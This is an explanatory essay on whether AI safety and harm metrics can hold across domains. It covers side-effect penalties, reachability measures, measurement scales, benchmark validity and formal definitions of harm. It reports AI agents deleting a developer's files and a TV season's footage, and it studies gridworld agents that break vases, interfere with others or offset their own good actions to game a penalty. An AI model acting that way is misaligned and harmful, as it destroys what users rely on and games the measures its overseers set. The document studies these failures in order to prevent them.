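# Can a Safety Metric Hold Across Domains, or Must Harm Be Defined Locally?

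## What it would mean for a safety metric to hold everywhere

A safety metric is a rule for assigning a number or rank to an action, system or outcome, intended to track how harmful or risky it is. Airlines count accidents per million flights, software teams grade incidents from minor to critical, and AI developers report how often a language model refuses harmful requests. Each of these metrics was developed for one domain, a field of use with its own typical tasks, affected people and rules. Some AI safety researchers hope for a metric based on quantities that mean the same thing in every domain, such as how much an action makes impossible afterwards or whether it can be undone. Others hold that harm depends on who suffers it, in what setting and by whose standards, so it has to be defined separately in medicine, banking and software.

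Safety engineers distinguish hazard, harm and risk, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is a possible source of harm, harm is the damage itself, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

### One deletion, three records

Suppose an automated assistant with access to an organisation's data deletes one record. If the record is a note of a penicillin allergy in a patient's chart, its absence is a hazard, but nobody comes to harm until a doctor prescribes penicillin, and by then restoring the note does little for the patient. If the record is a file under version control, where a program keeps every earlier version, a programmer who notices the loss can restore the file with one command. If the record is a line in a bank's ledger showing that a customer paid in 900 euros, the bank can probably rebuild it from backups, but until it does, the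 customer's balance is wrong and a rent payment may bounce.

These events are nearly the same on the disk, so a metric based only on the disk's contents will score them alike. To score them differently, a metric has to include other information, such as whether backups exist, or who relies on the record and for what.

Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an AI agent had apparently deleted the whole final cut of a Swedish reality competition. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a coding agent that allegedly wiped out a developer's work. Counting the deleted files would not settle which loss was worse.

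### The hope for transfer

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) presents the hope for a general measure in a form that later work adopted. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over whenever that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption in advance. Changes that an agent causes but its task does not require are called side effects.

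Amodei and colleagues thought side effects were worth addressing in general, rather than separately for each task, because side effects resemble one another more than the tasks do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, and even a factory robot will have similar objects to avoid. The researchers also expected side effects to be bad on average, because a room's current state may well reflect what people want, and disturbing the room moves it away from that state. They proposed a penalty for "change to the environment" that designers could either define once or train over many tasks. Ultimately, they wanted to see "successful transfer to totally new applications".

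*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not present a penalty on side effects as a replacement for extensive testing or careful thought about how each deployed system might fail. It describes side effects as a proxy for harm to other people's interests, so there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) also argued that penalties written case by case can be good enough for an agent in a narrow set of environments, but that they take a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale as environments become more complex and diverse. In one of their examples, which is close to that of the deleted record, an agent removing a computer virus should avoid deleting files unnecessarily.

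### A vase on the floor

Formulas for these penalties use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In one example, a robot has to carry a box to the far wall of a room with a vase on the floor.

A *state* $s$ is a complete description of the room at one moment: where the robot and the box are, and whether the vase is whole. An *action* $a$ is something the robot can do, such as stepping left. Doing nothing is also an action, called the no-op. The *transition function* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Walking into the vase almost certainly leads to a state where it is broken, and no action can repair it. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the number the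 robot receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$, here 1 for delivering the box and 0 for everything else.

A *value function* adds up the rewards still to come. The value of a state under the best possible policy is

$$V_r(s) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots \right], \quad s_0 = s,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance events and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the reward lies 4 steps away by the straight path through the vase and 6 steps away by the detour. The reward is then worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ by the straight path and $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ by the detour. The best policy goes through the vase, because the vase does not appear in the reward at all.

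An *impact measure* puts it back in, without naming it. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is the *baseline*, the state that the formula compares with the actual one, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance counts. If breaking the vase adds a total discounted penalty of more than about 0.125, the detour becomes the better route. The agent can still do damage that the task requires. An agent making an omelette must break eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them.

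Choosing a baseline is hard. The simplest candidate is the starting state, the room as the robot found it. But then changes that other people make also count against the robot, so if a visitor comes to take the vase home, the robot can avoid a penalty by getting in the way. A second candidate is the room as it would be now if the robot had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using the example of a vase that will smash when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. An agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent can collect its reward and then match the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt.

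They therefore favour a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had replaced only its latest action with inaction. Even this works only if inaction is harmless. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the counterexample of a self-driving car about to enter a curve, which would crash if it did nothing.

The same difficulty arises with records. If the hospital's own software was going to purge the allergy entry that night, the entry would be gone by morning even if the assistant had done nothing. By then, the assistant's deletion scores zero against the inaction baseline but in full against the starting state.

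The measured distance also depends on how one describes the state. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant environment under one description and a constantly changing one under another.

### What kind of number a score is

Two metrics can both give an action a 5 but convey different amounts of information. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be transformed without changing what they mean.

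An ordinal scale conveys only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), and any other labels that kept the order would work as well. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit by a rule of the form $x' = ax + b$. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary and conversions take the form $x' = ax$. The type of scale limits what one can conclude from a measurement. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 140 and 86, so the ratio depends on the scale. Statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale are of little use in science, according to the encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory*.

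This matters as soon as someone averages severity grades. Suppose one assistant causes two incidents, of grades 1 and 4, and another causes two of grade 3. The averages are 2.5 and 3, and the second assistant looks worse. Relabel the grades 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, which keeps their order, and the averages become 5.5 and 3. Now the first looks worse. (Stevens thought such averages improper on ordinal scales, strictly speaking, though he admitted that they often lead to fruitful results.)

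Many safety scores are in this position. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks, standardised tests that give each AI system a score. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. Continuous scores may not have equal steps either, so halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm. For their own test of how chatbots answer teenagers in distress, Yu and colleagues had experts convert the clinical action levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 into severity weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which makes the last step six times as large as the first.

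### Four things "universal" can mean

Someone who calls a safety metric universal may be claiming any of the following:

1. *Same formula.* People can compute the metric in every domain.
2. *Same ranking.* In every domain, the action with the higher score is the more harmful one.
3. *Same amount.* A score of 5 stands for the same amount of harm in every domain.
4. *Same threshold.* A score that is acceptable in one domain is acceptable in all of them.

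A safety metric can be computed in every domain and still rank harms badly. Deleted records, for example, can be counted in the hospital, the software firm and the bank. But an assistant that deletes 500 expired canteen menus from the hospital's server scores 500, while one that deletes a patient's allergy entry scores 1. Naiff and Goel retell a case in which an AI's actions push the Earth slightly off balance and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human counts as trivial by comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact needs to specify which changes matter to people. A large part of the dispute is over how much it needs to specify and whether something more abstract would suffice.

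The record count lacks *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as personality directly and have to argue that their questions capture it. Harm and safety pose a similar problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found evidence for construct validity in 53.4% of the articles. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" as one example.

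One way to check construct validity is to see whether tests of the same concept agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Weak agreement can mean that some of the tests are bad or that they capture different, equally legitimate versions of the concept, so this result alone does not favour either side. A test may also barely distinguish between models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into one score that readers commonly take as a measurement of a model's safety. On three of its question sets, the average pass rate is between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passes almost every item.

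A metric can rank incidents correctly within every domain and still give the same score to very different amounts of harm. For example, a hospital and a software team can both grade incidents from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning a death at the hospital and a day's outage for the software team.

Researchers who compare survey answers between countries have studied this gap as measurement invariance. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* distinguishes three levels. At the lowest level, the same questions measure the trait in each country. At the middle level, a one-unit increase also means the same thing in each country. At the highest level, called scalar invariance, the starting points also agree, so the same score represents the same level of the trait, as *Exploring the Accuracy and Consistency of a School Readiness Assessment Tool* explains. Temperature shows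 why the middle level is not enough to compare scores. A degree Celsius and a kelvin are steps of equal size, but 5 °C is far from 5 K.

Suppose the hospital and the bank agree that their grade 5 incidents are equally bad, but don't know how much worse a 5 is than a 4. They could compare single incidents. To add up harm across the two institutions, they would also need each step between grades to represent the same amount of harm, and both scales to have the same zero.

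Agreeing on how much harm a score represents does not settle how much harm is acceptable. Suppose a score of 5 means a one in ten thousand chance of a death in every domain. A surgeon and a patient may reasonably accept that risk for an operation the patient needs, but the hospital would be unlikely to accept it from an assistant that tidies its files. Safety engineers record such decisions as target probabilities of dangerous failure, for instance in integrity levels, which grade how rigorously a function must be built and checked. A regulator could also set the same numerical limit for every domain without defining how much harm the number represents. The hospital and a software team would then obey the same limit but permit different amounts of harm.

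### Three things "local" can mean

The claim that harm is local also has more than one meaning. It may mean that the *kinds* of harm differ between domains. A formula that counts injuries and lost money covers much of what can go wrong in the hospital and the bank, but it misses the harm when an archive loses the only copy of a letter.

It may mean instead that domains recognise the same kinds of harm but give them different *weights*. Suppose deletion A scores 1 for injury and 4 for money, and deletion B scores 2 for injury and 1 for money. With equal weights the totals are 5 and 3, so A is worse. If injury counts five times as much, the totals are 9 and 11, so B is worse. Different weights can therefore reverse a ranking, but they don't always. A domain that doubles both weights gets 10 and 6, which keeps the order the same and changes only how much harm a given score represents.

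The claim that harm must be defined locally may mean only that *thresholds* differ. A hospital and a bank might agree on every score, but the hospital might forbid anything above 3 while the bank accepts scores as high as 8. Someone who believes only that thresholds are local can still accept a common unit of harm.

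## General definitions of harm and the local inputs they need

Philosophers have tried to define harm by what every harm does to the person who suffers it, rather than by listing kinds of harm. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, the most widely held of these definitions, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this in terms of possible worlds, comparing how well off the person is as a result of the event with how well off she is in the most similar world where it does not happen.

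Such a definition would cover both the hospital and the bank. Deleting a penicillin-allergy note from a patient's chart harms her if she would otherwise have been healthier, and deleting a deposit from the ledger harms a customer if his rent payment would otherwise have gone through.

On a *causal account*, an event harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state. This requires a definition of a bad state, and in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg find problems with each of the usual ones. If a bad state is one that is bad in itself, such as pain, the account implies that killing someone painlessly does not harm her. If it is a state worse than her earlier one, the account implies that a mother who drugs her recovering son to keep him as ill as he was does not harm him. *What it means for an event to harm* nevertheless defends a causal account with a historical baseline.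 If a bad state is one she would be better off without, the account relies on a counterfactual comparison after all.

### A formula with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned the counterfactual account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. An agent takes action $a$ in context $x$, which covers everything the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history. The outcome is $y$, and the utility $U(a,x,y)$ measures how good the result is by the affected person's own preferences. The formula compares $a$ with a *default action* $\bar a$, which plays the same role as the baseline in an impact measure and need not be inaction. $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default action would have produced.

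To estimate what would have happened to the same person, one needs a *structural causal model* $\mathcal{M}$, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes and on chance factors, such as a patient's genes. The harm is then

$$h = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\bigl[\max(0,\; U^* - U) \,\big|\, a,x,y\bigr].$$

Here $U$ is the utility the person actually received, and $U^*$ is the utility she would have received from the outcome $Y_{\bar a}$ of the default. The formula counts the difference where she would have done better under the default, and zero where she would have done worse. It then averages these values, weighting each by its probability given what actually happened. Because nobody knows $y$ before the agent acts, one also averages $h$ over the possible outcomes to get the *expected counterfactual harm*, $\mathbb{E}[h \mid a,x;\mathcal{M}]$. Benefit $b$ has the same formula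 with the two utilities swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Suppose half of all patients with a disease recover untreated. Treatment A saves 60% of the rest and kills no one. Treatment B saves 80% of the rest but kills 20% of those who would have recovered. Out of 100 patients given A, the 50 who would have recovered survive, along with 30 others. Out of 100 given B, only 40 of those 50 survive, along with 40 others. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80%.

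If survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is the share of patients who die but would have lived untreated. That share is 0 for A and 0.10 for B. The expected benefits are 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, so each treatment raises expected utility by 0.30 compared with no treatment.

This difference cannot be calculated from the survival figures alone, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. If 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with B, the harm could be anywhere from 0, if B kills only patients who would have died anyway, to 0.20, if it kills only patients who would have recovered. Richens and colleagues get 0.10 because they assume in their causal model that an allergy to B is equally common among patients who would and would not have recovered without treatment.

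They also proved a more general result about metrics based on outcomes. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, as A does compared with B. For any objective that depends only on actions, contexts and outcomes, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a strictly harmful action can maximise the objective, even if the agent retrains. The theorem assumes only that the person's preferences depend to some extent on outcomes and that the agent has at least two actions besides the default. So, on the counterfactual account of harm, counting deaths or deleted files cannot give a harm metric that is reliable everywhere.

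Richens and colleagues make an agent avoid harm by having it maximise $U - \lambda h$, where $U$ is utility, $h$ is harm and $\lambda$, the *harm aversion*, sets how much extra weight harm receives. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes how statisticians disagree about whether $\lambda$ should be above zero. Dawid and Senn defend the standard practice of treating whenever the average effect is positive, which amounts to $\lambda = 0$. Mueller and Pearl would give the probability of harm more weight than the probability of benefit. Their position suggests treating only if the benefit exceeds $(1+\lambda)$ times the harm. Treatment B would pass that test for any $\lambda$ below 3.

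### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues tried their method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used other researchers' published model, fitted to data from randomised trials. It predicts how much a patient's schizophrenia symptoms improve on a given daily dose, as measured on the standard Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale. In the model, the effect of the dose varies randomly between patients. They defined utility as the improvement in symptoms and the default as a dose of zero.

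With $\lambda = 0$ the best dose was 19.3 mg a day, and with $\lambda = 100$ it was 17.3 mg. Near the best dose, slightly more improvement came with much more harm. Lowering the dose could halve the expected harm while reducing the treatment effect by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%.

These percentages don't show how little harm there was to remove. At 19.3 mg, the published parameters imply an expected improvement of about 10.4 points and an expected harm of about 0.005 points, which is why it takes such a large $\lambda$ to change the dose. "Harm" here also means only that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. Aripiprazole can make people restless, but the utility does not include restlessness, so a patient whose symptoms improve but who becomes restless counts as unharmed. Applying the same formula to the same trials with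 a broader utility could lead to a different recommended dose.

### A formula with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replaced the default action with a *default utility* $d$, a level of well-being that serves as the standard for the case at hand. In their definition, an action $x$ that leads to outcome $o$ harms a person if two conditions hold:

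- **H1.** The outcome is worse than the default: $u(o) < d$.
- **H2.** There is an alternative action $x'$ and a better outcome $o'$ such that doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

The amount of harm is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \min(d,\, u(o')) - u(o)\bigr),$$

calculated for whichever alternative makes it largest. For example, suppose Alice's restaurant bill is 100 dollars, the usual tip is 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. The default is then 0.2. Alice has only 5 dollars in cash and leaves 1. The harm is $\min(0.2,\, 0.05) - 0.01 = 0.04$. If she leaves all 5, the waiter still gets less than the default, but the harm is zero because she could not have given more.

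Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and calculate a harm of 0.16 for treatment A and 0.20 for treatment B. On their analysis, A harms a patient who dies under it if B would have saved her, which happens in $0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.16$ of cases. B causes every death that follows it, including deaths the disease would have caused anyway. B is more harmful than A under both definitions, but A harms patients only under the definition from Beckers and colleagues.

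Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would normally call A less effective, rather than harmful, for the patients whom only B would save. Beckers and colleagues answer that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Anyone trying to minimise harm would then prefer neglect to B, although B saves 30 more patients in every 100 than neglect does.

### When a second cause stands ready

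If the hospital's software was about to purge the allergy note anyway, the counterfactual account implies that deleting it does not harm a patient who receives penicillin the next day. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. In their standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, because he would have died anyway, but few people accept that conclusion.

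Beckers and colleagues solve the problem with a definition of causation that lets some facts stay fixed during the comparison. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

Richens and colleagues instead restrict the comparison to certain causal paths. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have, the researchers ignore the path by which Alice's theft prevents Eve's. They count only the direct effect of Alice's theft on Bob, which is harmful.

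Richens and colleagues admit that no single choice of paths suits every case. In one story, Alice steals 1 dollar from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing 2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two stories have identical equations, but most people think that Alice harms Bob only in the first. They therefore ignore the effect on Eve in the theft and include it in the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result.

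The solution from Beckers and colleagues has a drawback too. Suppose an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Their definition allows us to hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues think this is wrong, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

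### Failing to benefit

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman has harmed him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) treats this result as one of the most serious challenges to the account. Hanna defended the account against this objection and against pre-emption. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argued that the defence fails and that the account only appears to be neutral between theories of well-being. Anyone using the account must first decide what makes a life go well.

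Both formal definitions handle the golf clubs example by choosing a default in which Robin has no clubs. Different facts call for a different default. If Robin is a caddy who has received new clubs from Batman every season for years, Beckers and colleagues find it plausible that he should expect them, in which case Batman harms him by not giving them. Richens and colleagues hold that a shop clerk harms a customer by withholding clubs the customer has already paid for.

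The default can also differ between countries, as it does with tipping. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where tips make up much of a waiter's income, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues point out that the causal structure and the utilities can be exactly the same in both restaurants, so that only the default, which comes from local custom, differs.

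### People who would otherwise not exist

Suppose a woman is taking a medicine that damages embryos. If she conceives now, her child will have a painful disability but a life worth living. If she waits two months, she will have a different child. Waiting would not make the child she conceives now better off, because that child would never exist. This is Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*. Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* includes it among the main objections to the account.

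With waiting as the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues requires the child's utility in a world where she never exists. If that utility is set to 0 and her actual life is worth 0.6, the harm is zero. If nobody is willing to assign a value, the formula gives no result. A default utility set at the level of a healthy life satisfies H1, but it does not help much because H2 still requires an alternative that would have been better for this child.

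Some causal accounts avoid the comparison. Elizabeth Harman counts causing someone pain, disease, disability or death as harming that person, whatever would have happened otherwise. On that view, the woman harms her child. But as Richens and colleagues note, such an account has difficulty explaining why a loss is harmful when it leaves the person in a good state. For example, stealing half of a lottery winner's prize seems to harm the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

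### Should the concept go?

Alastair Norcross concludes from such cases that whether an act counts as harm depends on the conversation. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) recounts Norcross's example of a father who leaves his son half an estate. Without a will the son would have inherited everything, but he has neglected his father and deserves nothing. The will counts as harming the son in a conversation about his plans to invest the whole estate, but as benefiting him in one about his neglect. For Norcross, the underlying moral facts are only that an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another.

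Eggleston objects that this would allow strange reports such as "Yesterday I truly said that the act was a harming, but it was not a harming." He defends the standard account, on which some acts simply harm. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme instead ties the comparison to the situation. Each situation raises a question about what is good for the person, and only some alternatives are relevant to that question.

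A safety metric could accommodate Norcross's view by comparing an action with specified alternatives. An incident report could record that deleting the allergy note left the patient worse off than keeping it would have, but better off than replacing it with "no known allergies". The report could not then give the deletion a single harm score.

Ben Bradley goes further and thinks the concept of harm should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once wrongly believed escaped from burning things. But a metric that tracked only expected well-being would rate treatments A and B as equal, so people who think doctors are right to prefer A have a reason to keep some notion of harm.

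Johansson and Risberg want to keep the concept of harm and deny that it depends on context. They define harming someone as adversely affecting her well-being. This definition fits many of the difficult cases, but they do not analyse what it means to affect something adversely, so the definition cannot be used to calculate a score.

Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, raise a problem that agreeing on the comparison would not solve. If physical processes involve chance, there may be no fact about what would have happened without an event, and the event's value could range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. The formula of Richens and colleagues still gives a definite average if its causal model supplies the probabilities.

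### What stays fixed and what someone has to supply

Each definition has the same mathematical form in every domain. The table lists that form with the inputs a user has to choose.

| | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | Shortfall from the outcome under the default action, never below zero, averaged over chance | Shortfall from a better outcome that another action would have allowed, capped at the default utility, never below zero |
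| Utility | Whose preferences count, and which outcomes enter | The same |
| Default | An action or policy | A level of utility |
| Alternatives | Only the default | Every action that counts as available |
| Causal model | Equations, probabilities and the paths to include | Equations, probabilities and the variables to include |
| Combining harms | A plain sum over people, with a harm aversion $\lambda$ for decisions | Optional weights on probabilities and a penalty for harm concentrated on one group |

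Some domains have ready-made inputs, as when hospitals take utilities from published weights for states of health. In other domains, people have to argue about the inputs. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead 8 seconds before they would collide. It steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to react, so its list of alternatives contains only the fence and a much worse collision. Bob insists that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. Adding that alternative strengthens his complaint, because the manufacturer can no longer answer that anything else would have been worse.

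People who agree on the outcomes and their probabilities may still disagree about how to combine them. In another example, driving at 80% of the speed limit cuts the chance of a fatal crash on a trip from one in a million to one in two million. Expected harm is lower at the slower speed, but most buyers prefer a car that drives at the limit. Beckers and colleagues can match the buyers' choice by treating such tiny probabilities as zero. They note that people sometimes give small probabilities too much weight instead, as when many Americans drove rather than flew after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and more of them died as a result.

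Of all these inputs, the default can change the result most abruptly. The following figures come from the two-treatment model of Richens and colleagues, with nothing altered except the default:

| Expected harm of | Default: no treatment | Default: A | Default: B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

If no treatment is the default, A is harmless and B is not, but this reverses if B is the standard treatment and the hospital makes it the default, even though the patients, drugs and survival rates are the same. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and regard the freedom to choose it as an advantage, since people ask different questions about harm. Two hospitals can therefore use the same formula for a safety metric and rank the same two treatments in opposite orders.

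A default for each domain would not remove the problem, because within medicine the default can depend on the patient's history. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient who can take a medicine that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that cures her completely, with a utility of 1, but carries a risk of death, with a utility of 0. If that risk is 10% and she regards full health as the default, their formula gives an expected harm of 0.45 for the medicine and 0.05 for the operation. (Their simpler calculation leaves out the cap and gives 0.5 and 0.1.) If she has taken the medicine for years and grown used to it, the default may be 0.5. The medicine's expected harm then falls to 0 while the operation's stays at 0.05, so staying on the medicine becomes the less harmful choice.

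## How much of the world an action puts out of reach

Both formal definitions of harm need a utility for the person affected, but reachability measures are meant to work without one. They compare the states an agent can still reach after an action with those it could have reached otherwise, and treat the loss of reachable states as a sign of damage. A broken vase counts, even if nobody liked it, because the robot can no longer get back to a room with a whole vase.

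Krakovna and colleagues built a penalty on this idea in 2018 and revised it in 2019.

### From a number of steps to a score

The *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state three steps away has a reachability of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. The state the agent is already in has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never get to has 0. If $\gamma_r = 1$, distance stops mattering, and $R$ is the highest probability with which the agent can ever arrive at $y$.

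The simplest penalty is *unreachability*, the difficulty of getting from the current state $s_t$ back to the baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything it cannot undo, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

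$$d_{RR} = \frac{\ell(z_1) + \ell(z_2) + \dots + \ell(z_m)}{m}, \qquad \ell(z) = \max\bigl(0,\; R(s'_t; z) - R(s_t; z)\bigr).$$

For each of the $m$ possible states $z_1, \dots, z_m$, one takes its reachability from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the agent's current state. Negative results become zero, so making one state easier to reach cannot make up for losing another. The score is the average of these losses.

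Suppose a model of a room has four states: the robot is on the left or the right, and the vase is intact or broken. Let $\gamma_r = 1$. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all four states, since it can cross the room and break the vase. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase. Breaking the vase puts 2 of 4 states out of reach, for a score of 0.5.

Krakovna and colleagues work through a similar case with two vases, ignoring the robot's position. Breaking one vase scores 0.5, and the same formula gives 0.75 for breaking both. The measure also penalizes substitutions. If the second vase would have broken by default and the robot breaks the first one instead, it can still reach two states, as many as it could have by default. But it can no longer reach the state in which only the second vase is broken, so the score is 0.25.

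If we extend the example to any number of vases, breaking $k$ of them scores $1 - 2^{-k}$. The first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001, so breaking a hundred scores just under twice as much as breaking one. Breaking more vases always scores worse, which isn't true under plain unreachability, but a robot that has already broken nine has very little reason to spare the tenth.

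### Sushi, a vase and a box

The formula still needs a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent has to reach a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a loss of reachable states, so the agent knocks the dish off to stop the person from eating it. The researchers call this *interference*. The inaction baseline already includes the person eating the sushi, so the agent has no reason to knock the dish off.

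The second world is the conveyor belt with the vase, where the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to put a rescued vase back, which the researchers call *offsetting*. With relative reachability, this incentive comes from discounting. States with a broken vase are a few steps further away from a room with a whole vase than they are from the baseline, so the agent keeps receiving a small penalty at each step after the rescue. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive. It penalizes the agent once for lifting the vase, when the agent earns the reward, and afterwards a vase standing safely on the floor is the default.

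But comparing single steps misses delayed damage. If an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it falls, the baseline includes the fall too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both worlds forward with the agent doing nothing, and average reachability along each run, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ on step $k$. If the vase breaks after two steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, 81% of the weight is on steps where it is broken.

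In the third world, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it down is quicker but traps it permanently in a corner. Pushing it right leaves it movable, although the agent ends up on the other side and cannot restore the exact starting position. Both pushes are irreversible, so unreachability gives each the maximum penalty and the agent takes the quicker route. The relative reachability penalty is lower for the push to the right because it leaves many more box positions reachable.

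### Which combinations passed

The experiment used *tabular Q-learning*, in which an agent keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and updates it by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

| Measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
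| Unreachability | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| | Inaction | Pass | Pass only without discounting | Fail |
| | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| | Inaction | Pass | Pass only without discounting | Pass |
| | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Attainable utility, a related measure that compares how well an agent could pursue many goals, also passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline avoids interference in the sushi world only by accident. The agent can never restore the starting state there, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect what the agent does.

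An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so those two worlds test whether a penalty introduces a new fault. The box world, where the unpenalised agent scored 0, was the only one where a penalty had to prevent damage the agent would otherwise cause.

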